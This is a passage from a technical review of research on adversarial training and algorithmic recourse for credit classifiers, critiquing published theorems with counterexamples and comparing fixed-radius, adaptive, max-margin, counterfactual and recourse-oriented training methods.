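In the two validity theorems, validity means the probability of approval that a model assigns to its own recommended profile, not the share of recommendations it accepts. For linear models, let x′_std and x′_rob be the profiles recommended under the two models. The published theorem states that validity is at least as high under the standard model if

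|f_std(x′_rob) − f_std(x′_std)| ≤ Δ‖x′_rob‖₂

The proof starts from the inequality it should prove, f_std(x′_std) ≥ f_rob(x′_rob), and derives this condition from it. At best, that would show that the condition is necessary. Even that argument fails in general, because one step takes absolute values on both sides of an inequality, which can reverse it (−5 ≤ 1, but 5 > 1).

In a simple case, the condition holds but the opposite of the conclusion is true. Suppose the standard model has weights w, the robust model has weights 2w, and both recommend the same profile, which scores 1 under the standard model. The left-hand side of the condition is 0, so the condition holds. But the standard model gives the profile a probability of 73%, and the robust model gives it 88%.

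Adversarial training would rarely double the weights, but the theorem also fails for weights that it does produce. In the earlier one-feature example, where the model should refuse 30% of people, standard training gives the score 2x + 0.847 and adversarial training at ε = 0.5 gives x + 0.847. An applicant at x = −1 uses SCFE with a target score of 2.197 and a heavy distance penalty of λ = 10.

- Under the standard model, the gap is 3.35 and the change is 3.35 × 2/14 = 0.479. She moves to −0.521 and her score is −0.20, so the model refuses her again.
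- Under the robust model, the gap is 2.35 and the change is 2.35 × 1/11 = 0.214. She moves to −0.786 and her score is 0.06, so the model approves her.

The standard model scores these two profiles at −0.20 and −0.73, a difference of 0.53. The two weights differ by 1, so Δ must be at least 1, and the right-hand side is at least 0.786. The condition therefore holds, yet only the robust model's recommendation succeeds. The theorem covers models without an intercept, but both models here have the same intercept, so it cancels out of the proof.

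A correct condition has to require a large difference instead of a small one. The robust model's score for any profile x is within Δ‖x‖₂ of the standard model's. The standard model therefore has the higher validity whenever

f_std(x′_std) − f_std(x′_rob) ≥ Δ‖x′_rob‖₂

If the difference has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than Δ‖x′_rob‖₂, the robust model has the higher validity. Between these two limits, the lemma does not determine which model has the higher validity. As Δ grows with training, this undecided range widens, while the published condition becomes easier to satisfy. Krishna and colleagues report that, for their models, over 90% of test cases met the published condition for a large number of training iterations. Validity was higher under the standard model in all of those cases, though the theorem does not imply this.

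For wide networks, a second lemma first bounds the distance between the two sets of kernel weights by Δ_K‖y‖₂, where Δ_K is the size of the difference between two inverse matrices (K + βI)⁻¹, one computed from the original cases and one from the attacked copies. The lemma is correct, and its bound is better than the linear one because it doesn't grow with training time and it shrinks to zero as the attacked copies approach the originals. It does grow with the number of training cases, since ‖y‖₂ is √n for n outcomes coded as ±1. In the two-borrower example with β = 0.2, the bound is 0.495 × √2 = 0.70, which equals the distance between the weights.

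The second validity theorem uses this lemma in the same way as the linear one and has the same flaw. Its condition is

‖(k_rob(x′_rob) − k_std(x′_std))ᵀ w_std‖ ≤ ‖k_rob(x′_rob)‖ Δ_K ‖y‖₂

where k lists the similarities between a profile and each network's training cases, and w_std now stands for the kernel weights. Suppose that both networks in the two-borrower example recommend moving to 0.5. The left-hand side is |0.20 − 0.25| × 1.43 = 0.07 and the right-hand side is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, so the condition holds. The standard network's score is 0.36 and the robust network's is 0.38, so validity is higher under the robust network.

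These scores are also hard to read as probabilities. The kernel formula fits outcomes of ±1 by squared error, but the theorem passes the score through the logistic function. If the network perfectly fits a borrower who repaid, the borrower's score is 1, which becomes a probability of only 73%.

### When is the direction certain?

In the formulas behind the theorems, SCFE's cost and validity still depend on the gap between present and target scores, the steepness of the score and the distance penalty. C-CHVAE's cost depends on how far it must search among the codes and how much the decoder stretches that distance. A reasonable conjecture is that SCFE recourse has a higher cost, or falls short more often, where adversarial training flattens the score more than it narrows the gap. This often happens in the linear examples with distant targets. Proving the conjecture would require showing for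 which data and penalties the flattening occurs.

*Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) includes a lemma that no successful recourse can be shorter than the applicant's distance to the decision boundary. If adversarial training increases that distance, the shortest possible recourse must also get longer with any search method.

If the standard model approves every profile that the robust model approves, then any change that gets a person approved by the robust model also gets them approved by the standard one. The smallest change a person needs for approval is therefore never smaller under the robust model, in any norm. The condition holds for ℓ2 training on two Gaussian groups with uncorrelated features of equal variance when the group to be refused is the larger one, because the boundary then moves away from that group without turning. It fails for ℓ∞ training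 in the 26-feature example. The standard model refuses a person with 0.1 on the strong feature and −0.3 on every weak one, giving them a score of −4.3, but the model trained at ε = 0.3 approves them.

*ElliCE* (2026) uses such nested sets to prove that recourse requires larger changes under a different kind of robustness, in which the recommended profile must satisfy every model in a set of nearly equally good linear models instead of just one. Enlarging the set removes acceptable profiles, and the ℓ2 distance to the nearest remaining one strictly increases, provided that the original model rejects the applicant and the recommendation for the smaller set isn't the zero vector. The models need not be adversarially trained, so the result does not settle the question that Krishna and colleagues asked.

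The 2024 paper's claims have changed little since *On the Impact of Adversarially Robust Models on Algorithmic Recourse*, an earlier version, announced bounds on both cost and validity. The paper's proceedings page shows no correction, and there appears to be no later theorem that gives the direction of the effect for adversarially trained models in general.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) studies recourse that must remain valid when the model changes. It notes that an established method, ROAR, can recommend very costly recourse. ROAR's optimisation problem is non-convex even for linear models, so it was unclear whether the cost was unavoidable or the search had missed a cheaper option. The paper gives an algorithm that provably finds the cheapest recourse of this kind for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. For an ordinary linear model,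 the distance formula already gives the cheapest route to approval, so experimenters can check how much of the cost they measure comes from the search.

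## What did the experiments on recourse cost and validity find?

Krishna and colleagues found that recourse cost was higher under adversarially trained models than under standard ones, and that the difference grew with the training radius. Validity fell as the radius grew and averaged zero at radii above 0.2. These results could have several causes, some of which have little to do with how far a refused applicant must move.

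### Three tables and eight radii

Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regression and small ReLU networks at adversarial training radii of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. They then searched for recourse with SCFE, growing spheres, C-CHVAE and ROAR. They used three datasets, two of which are German Credit and Adult. They call the third COMPAS but describe it as 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The usual COMPAS dataset covers 7,214 people in Florida.

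Krishna and colleagues present the results as plots. They call the rise in cost significant without giving its size, and report that cost was always higher under the robust model than under the standard one. On most tabular datasets, the difference was largest for SCFE, where it also grew most smoothly. They attribute the rougher curves of growing spheres and C-CHVAE to random sampling. They suggest that drawing more samples also makes the differences smaller for these two methods.

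### The networks were small

Each hidden layer has only twice as many units as there are inputs (28 units for 14 inputs), although the captions describe the networks as wide. The neural tangent kernel of a finite network is an average over its units, so its random fluctuation at the start of training is of the order of 1/√m for m units, or about 19% for 28 units and 1% for 10,000. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the infinitely wide networks in the theorems.

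Krishna and colleagues also varied the network's size on Adult, at a radius of 0.3. They added hidden layers in one test and widened the layers of a two-layer network in another. Neither change had much effect on the cost difference or on validity. The cost result suggests that the difference is not limited to very small networks. The validity result is much less informative, because average validity was already zero at this radius and could not fall further.

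### What does the average cost include?

If no recommendation succeeded at a radius of 0.3, there were no successful recommendations whose costs could be averaged. Yet Krishna and colleagues report cost differences at that radius. Either their costs include failed recommendations, or they measured cost and validity with different limits on the search. Their formula divides the distance by the size of the test set, but it is unclear from the formula how they count failed searches.

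Suppose, for example, that under the standard model the search finds recourse for all 100 refused applicants, at an average cost of 1. Under the robust model, it succeeds for 60 people at an average cost of 0.8. For the other 40, it stops at a distance of 3 without finding recourse.

| Treatment of the 40 failures | Average cost under the robust model |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.80 |
| Count them as zero | 60 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.48 |
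| Count the distance where the search stopped | (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 3) / 100 = 1.68 |

The same searches make recourse cost look either lower or much higher than under the standard model, depending on how failed searches are treated. Leaving them out tends to hide a rise in cost, because the people who need the largest changes drop out of the average. The reported rise is therefore easiest to interpret at small radii, where fewer searches failed.

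### Did the searches stop too early?

Krishna and colleagues measured validity "under resource constraints" but do not specify the constraints. They conclude that finding recourse takes a lot of computation when the model is robust. A lender could solve that problem by searching for longer, which would not help if there were no recourse to find.

For SCFE, adversarial training can slow the search directly. Ignore the distance penalty and suppose that the search takes plain gradient steps of size α on the squared gap between the score and the target. For a linear model, each step moves the features by 2α × gap × w, which raises the score by 2α × gap × ‖w‖₂². Every step therefore closes a share 2α‖w‖₂² of the remaining gap. For the average defaulter in the 26-feature example, with α = 0.01 and a target score of 2.197, this gives:

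| Training radius | ‖w‖₂² | Share of the gap closed per step | Steps until approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 26% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.96 | 3.9% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 19 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08% | 109 |

With a limit of 50 steps, the search would fail at a radius of 0.9, even though the distance to the boundary is the same as at 0.3. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, would be less affected.

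Growing spheres has a different weakness, which is that its random search tends to find approval farther away than necessary. Suppose there are 20 features and a flat boundary at distance D. Only about one random direction in 100 has a cosine above 0.50 with the shortest route to the boundary. If we ignore lucky hits in earlier shells, a search that draws 100 points per shell finds approval at a distance of about D/0.50 = 2D. With 1,000 points per shell, the cosine rises to 0.63 and the distance falls to about 1.6D.

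A search with 100 points per shell that stops at 2.2 would therefore usually succeed for an applicant at D = 1 and fail for one at D = 1.2, so a modest increase in the true distance can make validity drop sharply. Even when the search succeeds, its overshoot doubles the measured difference in cost between two models.

Krishna and colleagues saw a similar trend in cost when they gave the searches more iterations, which is evidence against the search limit being the main reason for the higher costs. They report no such check for validity.

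### Did the methods aim too far?

Even when the boundary stays where it is, shorter weights can raise SCFE's costs and make it fall short, but they do not affect growing spheres or C-CHVAE. This could explain the larger cost difference for SCFE at least as well as the difference in sample sizes does. But costs also rose for the methods without a target score, so the target cannot be the whole explanation.

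ROAR can also fail when the weight vector is short, because it looks for a profile that stays approved when the model's weights change. In a linear model without an intercept, if the weights can change by up to ρ in ℓ2 norm, the lowest score for a profile x′ is w·x′ − ρ‖x′‖₂. This is never positive when ‖w‖₂ ≤ ρ, so no change by the applicant can meet ROAR's requirement, even if ordinary approval is easy to reach.

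The result for German Credit is harder to explain. In the one-feature example with the same class balance, adversarial training lowered the cost of recourse to the boundary, but Krishna and colleagues found that costs rose on all three tables. German Credit may not behave like the example, or part of the increase may come from how the methods search and how the averages treat failures.

### Did some models give everyone the same answer?

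If a model gives every input the unfavorable outcome, no search method can find recourse, so validity is zero. For logistic regression with an intercept, we can calculate the radius at which ℓ∞ adversarial training produces a model whose output doesn't depend on its inputs.

1. Start with all weights at zero and the intercept at the log-odds of the favourable outcome. If a share π of people belong to the favoured class, the model gives each of them a probability of 1 − π of being in the wrong class. For everyone else, the probability of the wrong class is π.
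2. Now add a small weight vector w. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average features of the favoured class and of everyone else. To a first approximation, the attacked loss falls by π(1 − π) × [w·(m₊ − m₋) − 2ε‖w‖₁].
3. Some w makes this positive only if the two averages differ by more than 2ε in at least one feature. The training problem is convex, so if no small weights reduce the loss, no large ones do either.

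All the weights are therefore zero once ε reaches half the largest difference between the class averages in any column. This holds for any training data and any class balance. At ε = 0.2, the model gives every input the same output unless the class averages differ by more than 0.4 in some column.

That condition is hard to meet if every column runs from 0 to 1. Suppose education is on a scale from 1 to 16 and averages 12 in one class and 10 in the other. The rescaled difference is 2/15 = 0.13, so education alone could keep the model from collapsing only up to a radius of 0.067, half that difference. A two-valued column such as home ownership, with shares of 80% and 50%, could do so up to 0.15. Such a collapse could explain why validity fell to zero at radii above 0.2.

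It is not certain that this happened. Krishna and colleagues do not say how they scaled the features, which affects the threshold. Gradient descent might also stop before the weights reach zero. It is also unclear which columns they used. Their description of Adult includes race, gender and occupation, but Hardy and colleagues report dropping Adult's categorical features "in keeping with" Krishna and colleagues' work. Without those columns, the threshold could be much lower.

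A collapse is hard to spot from validity because the denominator is the whole test set. In Adult, where 76% of people are in the unfavourable class, a collapsed model refuses everyone. In German Credit it approves everyone, so nobody needs recourse. If the search covers only refused people, validity is zero in both cases.

The same problem arises before a complete collapse. Suppose a standard model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and the search finds recourse for 270 of them, so validity is 27%. If a robust model refuses only 50 and the search finds recourse for all of them, validity drops to 5%.

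Krishna and colleagues do not report clean accuracy or the share of people approved at each radius, which would show whether the model had collapsed to giving everyone the same decision. They do report that adversarial accuracy improves as the radius grows. A collapsed model would fit that pattern, because no attack can change its decisions. Its accuracy on Adult would be 76% with or without an attack, so a curve that levels off near this value would be a warning sign.

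One result, however, suggests that the network had not collapsed completely. Krishna and colleagues mapped the surroundings of an applicant in the Adult dataset using t-SNE, which draws data with many features as points on a plane. They describe fewer valid recourses at higher radii, up to 0.25, rather than none. But there would also be fewer valid recourses nearby if the robust network approved fewer people overall, so the map does not show that the boundary moved away from this applicant.

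### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Hardy and colleagues came closest to an independent replication, and they also found that recourse costs rose under adversarial training with a fixed radius. They tested three recourse methods (SCFE, growing spheres and C-CHVAE) on the Adult, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit datasets, with training radii from 0.05 to 0.2. For each model, they sampled 1,000 refused people and searched for recourse for them. Their networks have three hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, so they too are far from the wide-network limit.

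This design avoids some of the problems above. Every person in the sample needs recourse, and Hardy and colleagues also report each model's clean accuracy and its F1 score on the smaller class. The F1 score combines the share of that class the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. They attacked the models at several radii. Models trained at a fixed radius resisted attacks well up to that radius, but much less beyond it. A model that gave everyone the same answer would resist attacks at every radius, so a general collapse does not explain these results.

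However, Hardy and colleagues do not report validity, so their work cannot confirm the fall to zero. They also ran every recourse method with the CARLA library's default settings. A search limit or target score that suits a standard model may not suit a robust one, so the default settings could affect their recourse costs in the same way.

More recent papers address related questions. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) examines whether recourse amounts to an adversarial example, and finds that adversarial training seems to make this slightly less common. It also finds that SCFE usually gives lower average costs than adversarial attacks do, so the measured cost depends on the search method as well as the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactuals to train the model and then tests how this affects its robustness.

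### A test that could separate the explanations

The experiments did not measure the smallest change that gets each refused person approved using a method that is certain to find it. For logistic regression with no limits on the features, the distance formula gives this change directly. For a small ReLU network, it can be calculated exactly with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes using such programs to find counterfactuals that remain valid when a model changes.

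Each hidden unit needs one binary variable for whether it passes its input on, and the network is linear once these variables are fixed. With only 28 units, a solver should be able to find the smallest change or prove that none exists within the permitted range of the features.

The comparison should cover people whom both models refuse, since the average could otherwise change just because different people are in it. It should also report failures separately from costs. The explanations then predict different results:

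| Explanation | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| The boundary moves away from applicants | The smallest change for the same people grows with the radius |
| The search stops too early | The exact method finds recourse where the original search failed |
| The target score is too far away | Cost falls and validity recovers when the target is just past the boundary |
| The model gives everyone the same answer | The share approved goes to 0% or 100%, and clean accuracy settles at the share of the class it always predicts |
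| The average mixes successes and failures | The trend in cost changes when the average leaves out failures |

More than one of these could be true at once, and the combination could vary with the radius. The logistic regression part of the test takes little work because it needs only the trained weights and the test data.

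## Can a model be robust and still offer affordable recourse?

If a model rejects everyone within distance ε of an applicant, any recourse requires her to change her features by at least ε in the same norm, however the model was trained. But a model could be robust only to changes in features that people can fake, or use a smaller ε for some people.

The 26-feature example shows what defending fewer features can achieve. Suppose the lender verifies the strong feature, so applicants can misreport only the 25 weak ones, by up to 0.3 each. The soft-thresholding proof applies to each feature separately, so training against only these misreports sets the weak features' weights to 0 and leaves the strong feature's weight at 2. The last column gives the average defaulter's cost of reaching a predicted repayment probability of 90%.

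| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when the weak features are under attack | ℓ2 cost to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.4% | 71.1% | 2.41 |
| Defends all 26 features | 84.1% | 84.1% | 2.57 |
| Defends the 25 weak features | 84.1% | 84.1% | 2.10 |

The narrower defence protects just as well against the attacks that can occur, and it makes recourse easier than standard training does. However, it still lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, and it works only if the lender can verify the strong feature. Researchers have mostly tried other approaches.

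### A separate radius for each case

Training with a fixed radius defends a borderline case as widely as a clear-cut one. Adaptive adversarial training, which Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed for images in 2019, gives each training case its own radius εᵢ:

minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

After each pass through the data, a case's radius grows or shrinks by a constant factor, growing if the attack on it failed and shrinking if the attack succeeded. Suppose the factor is 10% and the model correctly refuses an applicant who is 0.13 from the boundary. Her radius grows from 0.100 to 0.110, 0.121 and then 0.133. At 0.133 the attack succeeds, so the radius drops to 0.120, and it then stays around 0.13 as long as the boundary doesn't move. If the model already misclassifies a case, every attack succeeds and the radius shrinks towards zero.

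Max-margin training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2018, works on the distances themselves:

minimise over w:  Σ over correct cases of max(0, d_max − dᵢ)  +  β × Σ over wrong cases of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here dᵢ is a case's distance from the decision boundary, which the method estimates with a PGD-based search. If d_max is 0.2, correct cases at distances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.50 add 0.15, 0.05 and 0 to the first sum. Training therefore concentrates on people near the boundary and gives no weight to those who are already at least d_max away.

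For a linear model, dᵢ is |f(xᵢ)| / ‖w‖\*, which stays the same if the weights and intercept shrink by the same factor. The first sum therefore gives no reason to shorten the weights, and under fixed-radius training it was short weights that made distant target scores take such large changes to the input to reach. The second sum does give a reason, because shrinking the weights brings a wrongly classified case's score closer to zero.

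### Seven networks on three tables

Hardy and colleagues trained seven networks on each of their three tabular datasets: one with standard training, four with fixed radii, one with adaptive radii and one with max-margin training. They show the results only as plots.

Adversarial training with fixed radii raised the cost of recourse. Adaptive radii gave lower costs than fixed ones, and max-margin training kept costs close to those of standard training on all three tabular datasets. On Adult and HELOC, fixed radii also tended to lower clean accuracy, and larger radii lowered it more. Adaptive radii lowered it about as much as a fixed radius between 0.05 and 0.10, while max-margin training lowered it only a little.

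Max-margin training made the networks more robust than standard training did, but less robust than training with fixed radii did. Hardy and colleagues call the combination of better robustness and unchanged recourse costs unintuitive and leave it for further research. They also estimated each case's distance from the boundary by finding the smallest successful attack, and the distances under max-margin training closely matched those under standard training. This makes the result more puzzling, because the attack success rate at radius r is the share of cases closer to the boundary than r, so robustness can hardly improve if the distances barely change.

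Robustness can improve even when the average distance to the boundary stays the same. Suppose three people are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.60 from the boundary under standard training, and 0.08, 0.15 and 0.55 under max-margin training. The average is 0.26 both times, but an attack of size 0.05 can flip one person's prediction under standard training and nobody's under max-margin training. If all three are refused applicants, though, the one who needed a change of just over 0.03 to be approved now needs one of just over 0.08. Hardy and colleagues checked for this effect by counting recommendations with an ℓ∞ cost below 0.05, and found about as many under max-margin training as under standard training.

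The attack success rate covers the whole test set, and in Give Me Some Credit 93% of people belong to the favoured class. The gain in robustness may therefore be mainly among approved people, whose distance from the boundary doesn't affect anyone's recourse. Reporting the rate separately for approved and refused people would show whether it is.

The paper's title, *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, holds at most for max-margin training, which Hardy and colleagues count as a form of adaptive training. For adaptive radii, they claim only that recourse costs are lower than with fixed radii. In a thesis on the same experiments, *Towards Improved Recourse Trade-offs with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Hardy (2023) more cautiously describes "minimal effects".

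It is also unclear whether either method beats a small fixed radius, since the experiments tested none below 0.05. In the 26-feature example, a fixed radius of 0.1 raised robust accuracy by about 3 points, while the average defaulter's distance from the boundary hardly changed in ℓ∞ and fell slightly in ℓ2. It may therefore be possible to make a model moderately more robust without an adaptive method, while making recourse hardly any harder.

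### Counterfactual training, term by term

Altmeyer and colleagues propose a different approach in *Counterfactual Training*, published in January 2026. During training, their method repeatedly searches for changes that would move training cases into another class, and uses what it finds to correct the model. Write s(x) for the model's raw score for the class that the search is aiming for. The objective is then:

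minimise over w:  L(f(x), y)  +  λ₁ [s(x′) − s(x⁺)]  +  λ₂ L(f(x″), y)  +  λ₃ [s(x′)² + s(x⁺)²]

1. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered cases.
2. The second compares a finished recommendation x′ with a real member of the target class, x⁺. It lowers the score of the recommendation and raises that of the real person. If the two look alike, the two effects cancel out, so the model has to change only when its recommendations are implausible.
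3. The third is the adversarial term. It takes an early point x″ on the way to the recommendation and trains the model to keep the original class there. This is the last point at which no feature has moved by more than ε. If the largest change so far is 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12, and ε is 0.1, the method uses the second point.
4. The fourth keeps the scores from growing without limit. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₃ = 0.25, the second and fourth terms alone are lowest when the real person scores 0.5/(2 × 0.25) = 1 and the recommendation scores −1. Without the fourth term, the two scores would drift apart for ever.

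None of these terms rewards recourse that requires only small changes, and the third works against any recourse smaller than ε. The method is supposed to reduce the changes required through how it treats features that people cannot change. Before comparing x′ with x⁺, it copies the recommendation's value for such a feature, for example age, into the real person's record.

In a linear model, the second term raises the weight on each feature in proportion to the difference x⁺ − x′ in that feature. Suppose the real person is 0.4 higher than x′ on age and 0.4 lower on debt. Without protection, training raises the weight on age and makes the weight on debt more negative by the same amount. With age protected, only the weight on debt changes, so the model relies relatively less on age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers if the features in each class are Gaussian and uncorrelated,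 with the same variances in every class.

### Cheaper on some tables, dearer on others

The experiments compared counterfactual training with standard training on four real tabular datasets, using a small network with 32 hidden units. Recourse cost is the average ℓ1 distance over successful recommendations.

| Table | Cost, age protected | Validity, age protected | Cost, nothing protected | Validity, nothing protected |
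|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 100% → 97% | +22% | 100% → 94% |
| California Housing | −44% | 100% → 100% | +33% | 100% → 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | +18% | 100% → 74% | −27% | 100% → 72% |
| Adult | no significant change | 99% → 70% | no significant change | 99% → 68% |

In California Housing, the protected "age" is the age of the houses in a district, so the 44% reduction in the effort recourse requires does not concern anyone seeking recourse. The reduction on Give Me Some Credit is large, but protecting age does not explain it well. Altmeyer and colleagues measured how much each network relied on age with integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the features. On Give Me Some Credit, reliance on age rose from 0.16 to 0.71 even though recourse became easier. On Default of Credit Card Clients, it fell from 0.20 to zero, but recourse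 became harder.

They suggest that the extra cost on that table comes from more plausible recommendations, which tend to lie further from the applicant. But costs on the same table fell by 27% when no feature was protected, even though the same plausibility term was in use.

The 27% fall is uncertain because the average omits the 28% of searches that failed. If the average cost under standard training is 1, the successful searches contribute 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.53 to the overall average. Adversarial training therefore doesn't lower the overall average if recourse for the other 28% would cost more than (1 − 0.53)/0.28 ≈ 1.7 on average. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that longer searches would raise validity, and that people care about how much they must change, not about the number of search steps. That reply is reasonable only if longer searches find recourse at similar cost, which Altmeyer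 and colleagues did not test.

The search method also affects the measured distance to approval. It looks for profiles that are typical of the target class according to the model, so it does not find the shortest route to approval under either kind of training.

Robust accuracy improved on all four tabular datasets, under both single-step attacks and PGD, with radii up to 0.1. Clean accuracy was largely unaffected except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. That dataset also had the largest reduction in recourse cost.

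To separate the effects of the adversarial term and the comparison with real people, Altmeyer and colleagues trained some networks with only one of the two. Networks with only the adversarial term were consistently more robust than standard ones, and their recommendations were more plausible in most cases, with clear gains on the real tabular datasets. The comparison term alone also improved robustness, and using both terms gave the most consistent results.

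This test could have shown whether the adversarial term raises recourse costs, but it measures only plausibility and accuracy, so the lower costs and lower validity could come from either term. Even a result for this adversarial term might not apply to ordinary adversarial training, because a point on the way to a plausible recommendation is usually a weaker attack than the worst change PGD can find.

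### Training a model so that recourse exists

Ustun and colleagues check whether a finished linear model offers recourse. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, instead make recourse part of training, by turning adversarial training around:

minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × min over δ in Δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), approve) ]

Δ is the set of changes that a person could reasonably make. The inner problem here is to find the most helpful change, and training makes the model more likely to approve the result, whereas adversarial training finds the most harmful change and makes the model resist it.

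In a linear model, recourse training rewards large weights on the features that people can change, while adversarial training penalises them. If a person can move each changeable feature by up to D in either direction, the best change raises the score by D‖w_A‖₁, where w_A holds the weights on those features. Recourse training therefore adds the loss ℓ(w·x + b + D‖w_A‖₁), whereas the loss under an ℓ∞ attack is ℓ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁). Recourse training can also lower its extra loss by raising b, which simply approves more people.

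In the experiments, people could change only one or two features in each dataset, by at most 0.75 standard deviations each. The table below compares standard training with recourse training when a gradient search is used to find recourse.

| Table | Clean accuracy | Refused people with recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.0% → 78.7% | 21% → 50% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% → 56.5% | 58% → 100% |
| Bail (released prisoners) | 64.3% → 62.9% | 32% → 100% |
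| German Credit | 60.0% → 52.7% | 80% → 86% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that their method does not sacrifice accuracy, which is hard to square with a loss of 10 points on COMPAS and 7 on German Credit. The COMPAS model has nearly stopped refusing people. Its precision (the share of approved people who belong to the favoured class) is 56.1%, and its recall (the share of the favoured class that it approves) is 99.1%. From these figures and the accuracy we can work out the approval rate:

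- The favoured class makes up (1 − accuracy)/(1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall) = 0.435/0.785 ≈ 55% of people.
- The model approves 0.55 × 0.991/0.561 ≈ 98% of everyone, compared with 72% under standard training.

A model that approved everyone would be about 55% accurate, almost the same as this one. The recourse rate of 100% covers only about ten refused people in each test set of 500. The same calculation for German Credit puts 28% of people in the favoured class, although 70% in that table are good risks, so the labels may be reversed.

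Ross and colleagues can also guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of people are either approved or have recourse. They do this by using held-out data to set the approval threshold. A threshold of zero would meet this condition by approving everyone, so they choose the threshold with the best F1 score among those that meet it.

Standard models can use the same procedure, and on three of the datasets they did about as well as models given recourse training. Their F1 scores were 0.722 on COMPAS, 0.777 on Bail and 0.442 on German Credit, compared with 0.721, 0.776 and 0.457 after recourse training. On Adult, recourse training was clearly better, with a score of 0.526 against 0.400. A lender who wants more people to have recourse could therefore try a lower threshold before changing the training method.

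Ross and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy, but they did test how often decisions stayed the same when they added random noise to the changeable features. With recourse training instead of standard training, this share fell from 97.6% to 92.6% on Adult and from 97.0% to 92.0% on German Credit, and rose slightly on the other two tables. Under deliberate attacks on the same features, including DeepFool, the share differed by less than 3 points between the two kinds of training on every table. Recourse training therefore did not make the models much easier to attack in this way, although its objective rewards sensitivity to these features. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) pursues the same aim with tree-based models. It reports that more people have recourse without a loss of accuracy, but warns that guaranteeing recourse to everyone is sometimes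 undesirable.

### Recourse that survives a change in circumstances

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, use "robust" in another sense, to describe a recommendation that stays valid if the applicant's own features shift by up to ε, for example because her working hours fall while she is building up her savings. The recommendation that requires the least effort never has this property, because it stops at the decision boundary. In their experiments, shifts of between 0.000001 and 0.01, with features measured in standard deviations, were enough to invalidate such recommendations.

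For a linear model, the applicant must clear the boundary by an extra ε‖w‖\* in score, which is the same as ordinary recourse with a higher threshold. Suppose the weights are 2 on age and −1 on debt, she can change only her debt, and ε is 0.1 in ℓ2. The extra score is 0.1 × √5 = 0.22, so she must reduce her debt by a further 0.22. If the model ignored age, a further 0.10 would be enough. Making recourse last therefore takes less additional change when the model relies less on features that people cannot change.

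Their regulariser, a penalty added to the ordinary loss, follows from this and has two parts. The first penalises the slope of the score with respect to the features that people cannot change. The second, which comes from research on resisting attacks, penalises curvature, meaning the largest gap within radius ε between the score and its straight-line approximation. Keeping this gap small makes the linear reasoning roughly hold for neural networks too.

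On five tabular datasets, one of them partly synthetic, the penalty raised the share of people with lasting recourse by up to 100%. The changes people had to make were generally about as large as under standard training, or smaller. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two datasets and did not fall on the other three. Ross and colleagues' method also provided recourse through small changes, but was generally less effective at making it last. Dropping the unchangeable features helped people find lasting recourse but often led to poor predictions.

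Lasting recourse also needs some robustness in the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a classifier that gives everyone recourse but nobody lasting recourse, because its approval region consists of stripes narrower than the possible shift. For recourse to last, the model must approve at least one profile along with everything within ε of it. If people can change every feature and any causal links between the features are linear, one such profile is enough to give everyone lasting recourse, though possibly at a high cost.

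### The methods side by side

All entries compare a method with standard training unless they say otherwise.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Recourse cost | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius (Hardy and colleagues) | lower on Adult and HELOC | much higher up to the training radius | higher | not reported |
| Adaptive radii (Hardy and colleagues) | similar to a fixed radius of 0.05 to 0.10 | higher | lower than with fixed radii | not reported |
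| Max-margin training (Hardy and colleagues) | about the same | moderately higher | about the same | not reported |
| Counterfactual training, age protected (Altmeyer and colleagues) | about the same on three tables, lower on one | higher on all four tables | from 66% lower to 18% higher | lower on three tables, by 3 to 29 points |
| Recourse training (Ross and colleagues) | 1 to 10 points lower | not reported, but about as many decisions survive attacks on changeable features | not reported | more refused people have recourse |
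| Penalty on curvature and unchangeable features (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | up to 3% lower | not reported | similar or lower | more people have lasting recourse |

Neither robustness nor recourse cost can be compared across all the rows. Hardy and colleagues report attack success rates instead of robust accuracy, and they measure cost as ℓ2 distance, while the last row and counterfactual training use ℓ1 distance. Counterfactual training is the only method with results in all four columns, but its costs have not been compared with those of training at a fixed radius. Max-margin training has the most even results, and the next step is to measure its validity and compare it with training at a fixed radius small enough to give the same robust accuracy.

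## Is costlier recourse always worse for the applicant?

Some low-cost recourse wins approval without making the applicant any more likely to repay. She may then default, or the lender may update its model and refuse her after all. If adversarial training removes only that kind of recourse, the higher cost may be worthwhile, although researchers who compare training methods usually count a rise in recourse cost as a harm.

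### Advice that fools the model

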